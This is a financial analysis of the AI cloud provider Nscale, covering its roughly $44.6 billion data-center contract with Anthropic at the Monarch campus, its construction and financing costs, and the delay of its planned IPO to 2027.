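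How Nscale pays for the stake affects how much cash it receives from the customer. Suppose a startup orders $100 million of computing power and pays with $80 million in cash and $20 million in its own shares. Nscale could generally record the full $100 million as revenue over the contract, but it could use only the cash to pay for electricity or repay a loan. The shares might be worth far more than $20 million if the startup did well, but if it failed, Nscale would lose both their value and the remaining payments.

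Nscale could instead buy the shares with cash. The startup might then use that money to pay its bills from Nscale, the same kind of circular financing that critics see in Nvidia's investments.

### What Anthropic has agreed to rent

Aker, one of Nscale's largest shareholders, confirmed in a regulatory notice that Nscale had a contract of roughly $45 billion at Monarch, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale later gave the value in its prospectus as up to $44.6 billion, across what Rijo describes as a series of agreements.

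| Term | Anthropic's agreements |
|---|---|
| Length | six years |
| Capacity | about 460 MW, in the first of three buildings |
| Chips | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Expected start | end of 2027 |
| Electricity | power plant on the site |
| Anthropic may terminate if | Nscale misses milestones or supply standards |
| Binding financing in September 2026 | none |

*Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) gave 2027 as the target for opening the campus, and ITPro's *Reports* specified the end of that year. According to the prospectus, the campus's first 2 gigawatts of power are due in the first half of 2028. These dates are compatible if Nscale installs Anthropic's first chips in late 2027 and adds the rest as more generators start up. Nscale plans to reach about 8 gigawatts by 2031.

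Generating power on site makes the supply standards harder to meet. A normal data center can draw on the public grid and use its own generators as a backup, but Monarch will need enough spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Three buildings of 460 MW would need about 1,725 MW if cooling and other systems added a quarter to the power for computing. A 2-gigawatt plant would have about 14% of its capacity to spare.

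The press accounts don't give Anthropic's milestone dates or the required level of service. A 99.9% uptime requirement, for example, would allow less than nine hours of interruption a year.

Google and Microsoft had both discussed renting the capacity that went to Anthropic. Capelouto presented their interest as a sign of intense demand, whereas The Next Web wrote that both companies passed on the deal. Whether they passed matters because they are the most obvious replacements if Anthropic leaves. Either company might still want the building once it is finished and powered, even if it had declined to wait for it.

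Anthropic may also take more of the campus. In October it was negotiating another contract of about $45 billion for a second 460 MW building, with a right of first refusal on the third, according to Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026). Nscale had probably not signed the second contract by 12 November, because its total contract value had risen by only $2.4 billion. A second contract would nearly double Anthropic's promised payments, but Nscale would have to finance another building full of chips.

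### How much the first building costs

Dina reported that the Anthropic campus needed at least $30 billion more. That figure might include work that also serves the later buildings, but a separate estimate for the first building alone is about as high. *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, by measuredai, puts servers at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt and the campus and its power plant at more than $20 billion. On those figures, Anthropic's servers would cost $23 billion and a third of the campus and power plant about $7 billion.

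Planning documents cited by The Next Web give a lower total cost of about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. If that covers the three buildings, as the amounts suggest, each would cost about $24 billion.

| Basis of estimate for 460 MW | Chips and equipment, $ billion | Building and power, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost per MW as Narvik | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| One third of the planning total | 16 | 8 | 24 |
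| measuredai's unit costs | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Additional funding reported by Dina | unknown | unknown | at least 30 |

Narvik is the cheapest site in the comparison, partly because it uses the public grid. The $30 billion figure is the safest because it comes from coverage of Nscale's latest filing, though it could include financing costs and a reserve for overruns.

Spread over 460 MW, the Anthropic contract is worth $97 million per MW, and Nscale still needs at least $65 million per MW in funding. Anthropic has therefore promised about $1.49 for every dollar Nscale still has to find. The rest of the August order book is worth about $65 million per MW, so Anthropic is paying roughly 50% more per MW. Newer chips and a dedicated power plant probably explain much of the difference.

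Anthropic's price per chip is also higher than Nscale's current average. Nscale's active and contracted GPUs increased by about 172,000 around the time of the deal. If all of these are for Anthropic, it will pay about $4.90 per GPU-hour, compared with the roughly $3 that Nscale earned in the third quarter. If some are for other customers, Anthropic's price is higher still.

### Would Anthropic's payments cover the cost?

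A simple model of the contract uses these assumptions:

- Anthropic pays the full $44.6 billion evenly over six years, or $7.4 billion a year.
- Electricity, staff, repairs and other running costs come to $1.1 billion a year, about 15% of revenue.
- The first building costs $30 billion. Lenders supply $21 billion at 8% interest, and shareholders supply $9 billion.
- Nscale repays the loan in six equal yearly payments, and taxes and interest during construction are zero.

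Nscale would have $6.3 billion a year after running costs. It would spend $4.5 billion of that on loan payments, leaving $1.8 billion for shareholders. The project would earn 1.39 times its annual loan payments, which would give lenders a reasonable cushion.

Shareholders would do much worse. They would receive $10.5 billion over six years for the $9 billion they put in, a return of less than 5% a year. The project as a whole would earn about 7% a year on the $30 billion, less than the 8% lenders charge, so borrowing reduces the shareholders' return.

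This leaves out what Nscale would still own when the contract ended. If the building and its share of the power plant cost $7 billion and last 20 years, about $5 billion of that cost would still be undepreciated after six. Adding $5 billion to the final year raises the shareholders' return to about 14%, even if the chips are worthless by then. Nscale would get that value only if Anthropic renewed or another customer wanted the site.

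Construction cost makes the biggest difference to shareholders' returns. If construction cost $24 billion, with the same 70% loan, shareholders would put in $7.2 billion and receive $16 billion over the six years. If the cost rose to $33 billion and shareholders had to pay the extra $3 billion, they would put in $12 billion and still receive $10.5 billion. Anthropic's payments under the contract can cover a loan of the assumed size in all three cases, but shareholders could make anything from a large profit to a loss.

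#### If delivery slips by a year

A delay would be worst after Nscale has bought the chips and drawn the whole loan, when a year without revenue would add $1.7 billion in interest. The effect of a delay also depends on whether Anthropic's six-year term begins when service starts or ends on a fixed date, which the press accounts don't specify.

| $ billion over the contract | Cash after running costs | Loan payments | Left for shareholders, who put in 9.0 |
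|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 37.8 | 27.3 | 10.5 |
| One year late, six full years of service | 37.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |
| One year late, five years of service | 31.5 | 28.4 | 3.1 |

Even if Anthropic still paid for six full years, the delay would turn a small gain for shareholders into a small loss, not counting penalties or any value left in the site. If the delay instead shortened the contract by a year, shareholders would lose about two thirds of their money. Lenders would get everything they were owed in both cases, though with the shorter contract, yearly cash would be only 1.11 times the loan payments.

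If Anthropic used the delay to terminate its contract, Nscale would owe almost $23 billion on a building with no customer. A new tenant might take it quickly, but the chips would already be a year old, and the tenant would know that Nscale needed the money.

A delay would cost Nscale much less if it came before the company bought the chips. Servers account for most of the $30 billion, and Nscale could postpone some orders until the power plant was nearly ready. But Nvidia's delivery schedule may not allow that, and Nscale would still face Anthropic's milestones.

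### The contracts outside West Virginia

Nscale's other contracts have more room for error. Customers other than Anthropic had promised about $56 billion under contracts that were not yet active in August. If running costs took 15% of that and rent another 10%, about $42 billion would remain.

The capacity under those contracts would cost roughly $26 billion to $32 billion to build, based on the earlier estimate from Narvik. If Nscale borrowed all of it at 8% and repaid it over 5.7 years, it would pay $33 billion to $41 billion in total. The contracts would cover that, with little to spare at the top of the range. The margin should be somewhat wider in practice, because landlords will pay for some of the buildings.

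These contracts are also easier to finance, since Microsoft accounts for most of their value. Nscale had arranged loans for several of the sites by September.

### Contracts first, loans later

The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called Nscale a "puny, relatively new entrant in the neocloud race". That is a fair description of what Nscale was running in September, when about 95% of its active and contracted GPUs were not yet in service. At a $35 billion valuation, investors would mostly be paying for data centers it had yet to build.

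Nscale says it has to sign contracts before it can get loans, as it did in Texas. A young neocloud will therefore always have contracts for far more capacity than it has built.

This order of events has worked for Nscale so far, but Monarch would need much more money. A $21 billion loan would be 11 times the size of the Texas loan, and the $9 billion from shareholders would be nearly three times what they had invested in all earlier rounds.

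Nscale also has little time. It announced its Microsoft contract in October 2025 and closed the Texas loan about ten and a half months later. At the same pace, it would close a loan for Monarch in mid-July 2027, less than six months before Anthropic expects its first chips. It would need other money to start the building and power plant well before then. According to Radar Digital, the Financial Times also reported in October that the campus still faced questions over permits.

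The debt market is probably big enough. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI-related debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029, and $21 billion is 0.3% of that. Nscale's difficulty will be persuading lenders to choose an unfinished campus run by a company that has little experience building at this scale.

Another Anthropic deal suggests how it might do so. In that deal, as Epoch AI describes it, a separate company borrows money to buy computing equipment for Anthropic and repays the debt with Anthropic's lease payments. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to support the debt up to a fixed limit, and lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Nvidia could provide similar support at Monarch, as it already does for some of Nscale's rent in Texas. Lenders might then accept the risk that Anthropic stops paying, but they would still need to know who covers the loss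 if Nscale finishes late and Anthropic leaves.

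## What was the IPO meant to fund, and what does its delay change?

Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion from its listing, about a twentieth of the cost of everything it has signed up to build. It gave no breakdown of how it would spend the money. The listing has reportedly been delayed to 2027, and Nscale already expects to need more funding for that year. It can probably keep its existing sites running without the listing, but the delay leaves it less time to finance the campus for Anthropic.

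### What Nscale planned to do with the money

In the September filing, Nscale said it would spend the proceeds on "general corporate purposes". It gave four examples, which Rijo quotes: data center projects, technology development, working capital (money to pay bills before customers pay theirs) and operating expenses. These cover nearly everything Nscale does, so the wording doesn't commit it to any project or amount. Nscale has never paid a dividend and doesn't expect to, so shareholders are unlikely to get any of the money back soon.

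Under SEC rules, a company must estimate how much of the proceeds it will spend on each main purpose or say that it has no specific plan. If it will use a material part of the proceeds to repay debt, it must disclose the interest rate and maturity, and if it will use them to buy another business, it must generally identify that business. Nscale's examples include neither use, so in September it probably didn't plan to spend much of the money on repaying loans or buying Anyscale. It could still buy Anyscale with its existing cash and use the proceeds to replace that cash. Press accounts of the November amendment don't mention any change to the wording.

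The lack of detail gives Nscale flexibility. It could use money from new shareholders wherever a project falls short, whereas its earlier financings mostly had narrower purposes, as Data Centre Review pointed out. Nscale would also never have to repay the shareholders' money.

### How far $3 billion would go

Bloomberg reported on 21 August that Nscale was considering an IPO as early as September, with a target of $3 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars*. The Anthropic contract became public a few days later and added at least $30 billion to Nscale's known funding needs. The reported target was still $3 billion when Nscale filed in September.

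| Funding need | Amount, $ billion | Share that $3 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic campus, money still needed | at least 30 | at most 10% |
| Other capacity signed but not delivered in August | 26 to 32 | 9% to 12% |
| Both together | at least 56 | about 5% at most |
| Debt on 30 September, without the convertible notes | about 3.2 | about 95% |
| Anyscale, if Nscale pays only in cash | 1.65 | all of it |

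The second row is a total cost, including some capacity that Nscale has already paid for or arranged loans to fund. Even so, the listing alone could not have paid for the construction program.

The IPO could have helped Nscale borrow the rest, because lenders expect owners to put in part of a project's cost. If lenders again provided 70%, $3 billion from shareholders could support $10 billion of construction. That $3 billion would be a third of the $9 billion that shareholders would have to put into the Anthropic campus.

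The listing would also turn the $3.36 billion of convertible notes into shares. This would bring in no new cash, but it would remove a debt that Nscale might otherwise have to repay. Together, the new shares and the conversion would leave Nscale with about $6.4 billion more funding that it never has to repay, which would make it a safer borrower. People familiar with the plans told the press that a listing would give Nscale access to a wider range of debt, Eastmoney reported.

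### Why investors and management disagreed on the price

Management wanted a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, according to Eastmoney. The investors' range is only 10% to 30% above the March valuation of $14.6 billion, although Nscale's order book had roughly doubled since early August.

Forkast gives one set of figures behind the higher price: contracted revenue of $18.1 billion a year and adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization of $13.6 billion. Both figures hold only if every contract is in service. At $30 billion, a buyer would pay 2.2 times those future earnings, which looks very cheap.

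However, Nscale must first spend at least $56 billion to finish the data centers. Adding that to the $30 billion gives $86 billion, or 6.3 times earnings. For an investor who values the company at $17.5 billion, the middle of the lower range, the total is $73.5 billion. That investor thinks the finished business is worth about 15% less than management does, but would pay 42% less for the shares. Because so much spending remains, small changes in how investors value AI data centers have a large effect on Nscale's share price.

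A lower valuation would leave existing shareholders with a smaller stake. Under the earlier assumptions about the notes, they would keep 82% of the company after a $3 billion share sale at a $30 billion valuation, and 69% at a $16 billion valuation.

CoreWeave, the closest precedent, raised about $1.5 billion when it listed in 2025, according to Data Centre Review. It had sought up to $2.7 billion but sold fewer shares than planned, at a price below its original range. Nscale might also have to accept a smaller sale.

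### How long the cash will last

The amendment's preliminary figures reportedly put Nscale's cash at $3.58 billion on 30 September. No figure was found for how much of this was restricted, meaning set aside for lenders or other specific uses. Most of the cash had probably just arrived, since investors paid $2.36 billion for convertible notes in the second half of September. Without the notes, Nscale would have had about $1.2 billion.

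Nscale's cash flow for the quarter could not be found either, but the debt figures give a rough minimum for how much cash it used. Debt rose by $5.38 billion between the end of June and the end of September. If Nscale received all of that in cash and had $3.58 billion left, it used at least $1.8 billion in three months, or $600 million a month. It also used most of whatever cash it had at the start of the quarter, so the true figure is probably higher.

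The table shows how long the money would last at that rate and at twice that rate.

| Money available from 30 September 2026 | $ billion | Runs out at $0.6 billion a month | Runs out at $1.2 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 3.6 | end of March 2027 | end of December 2026 |
| Cash and Nvidia's second $1 billion | 4.6 | mid-May 2027 | late January 2027 |
| Cash, Nvidia's money and about $3 billion of undrawn loans | 7.6 | mid-October 2027 | early April 2027 |

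The last row is optimistic because Nscale can use most of the undrawn loans only for particular projects.

These dates are consistent with a change in Nscale's statements. Eastmoney reported that Nscale had previously said its resources would last at least 12 months, but said in November that it would need more funding in 2027. Dobler (2026), in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*, also reported this need. This change is more informative than the statement Dina quoted from the amendment, that Nscale "will require additional capital". Almost any fast-growing company would include a general warning like that, but it is unusual to withdraw a 12-month assurance within two months, especially just after raising $2.36 billion.

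The most likely reason is that Nscale's short-term spending forecasts rose, and some of that spending may be for the Anthropic campus. Needing more money to build doesn't mean Nscale can't pay its existing bills, and the press accounts don't mention a formal warning that it might fail.

### How the listing slipped into 2027

In October, after Microsoft left the Loughton project, Wheatley raised the first public doubts about the listing, writing that it could be at risk. On 10 November, the Telegraph reported that executives were considering a pause until the next year. Reuters relayed the story in *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Two days later, Nscale filed its amendment, so it was still preparing to sell shares.

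The 3 December report of a March 2027 date, relayed by Eastmoney, was based on unnamed sources, who said the date could still change and the sale could come earlier.

Nscale delayed its IPO mainly because investors had become less confident about AI infrastructure and because it had run into construction problems in Britain and Norway, according to 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026). CoreWeave's and Nebius's shares fell sharply in November, which gave investors a cheaper way to buy into the same industry.

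Companies had raised $161.4 billion in IPOs by mid-September, the most since 2021, according to Bloomberg data cited by 杨. The delay therefore probably has more to do with neoclouds, and with Nscale's price, than with a general shortage of buyers. Nscale would have had little reason to wait if investors had offered $30 billion.

### Can Nscale afford to wait?

Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, reportedly says the company can stay private for now. That is believable if he means it can keep its existing business running. On the earlier estimate, day-to-day operations used at most about $47 million a month in the first half of 2026. Even at $100 million a month, $3.58 billion would last almost three years if Nscale could use all of it and had no large debts to repay.

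The claim is much harder to believe if it means that Nscale can build everything on time. Eastmoney reported that Anthropic can terminate its contract if Nscale fails to obtain financing or if the project starts late. Nscale could therefore lose the contract for lack of money before any construction deadline passes.

A March listing would leave about nine months before Anthropic expects its first chips. Lenders often want shareholders' money to go in first, so a delay in raising equity can also delay the loans. Nscale could start work in West Virginia with the cash it has, but that would leave less for Texas and Portugal.

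Chief operating officer Justin Osofsky has already slowed hiring until the listing is complete, according to Eastmoney. Slower hiring saves little compared with the cost of GPUs, and it could make delays at Nscale's sites more likely if it extends to the people who build and run them.

Waiting could also help Nscale get a better price. More of its GPUs should be earning revenue by March, and a company listing then would normally have to include audited accounts for 2026, so investors could judge Nscale on its full-year results. They might pay more if the new sites are profitable, but less if costs have risen as fast as revenue.

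### Raising money without a listing

Nscale could probably raise money most quickly by selling more convertible notes. It closed most of the September round within ten days of signing it. But investors other than Nvidia bought less than Nscale wanted even when they expected a listing soon. The delay makes new notes riskier, so buyers would probably ask for a larger discount, a higher interest rate or collateral.

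A private sale of shares would avoid adding debt. At a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion, raising $3 billion would mean selling roughly 14% to 16% of the company, before the notes convert. The sale would also be larger than any private share sale Nscale has completed. Private investors often insist on being repaid before other shareholders if the company is sold or fails, so the headline valuation can make such a deal look better than it is.

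Nscale could also sell a stake in a single campus. An infrastructure fund might put several billion dollars into Monarch in return for a share of Anthropic's payments, without taking on the risks of Nscale's other sites. Nscale would give up some of the profit, but the parent company would have to find less of the $9 billion.

New project loans don't depend on a listing, and Nscale arranged all five of its existing facilities as a private company. But project loans can't fully replace shareholders' money.

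If Anthropic paid 15% of its contract upfront, Nscale would receive $6.7 billion, more than twice its target for the IPO. Anthropic has a reason to consider this, since it needs the computing power and would otherwise have to find another supplier, but it would be taking a large risk on an unfinished campus.

Finally, Nscale could build more slowly. Postponing GPU orders would save the most cash. This would cost little at sites without customers. At sites with customers, Nscale would risk paying penalties or losing the customer, and lenders might then withhold money it was counting on.
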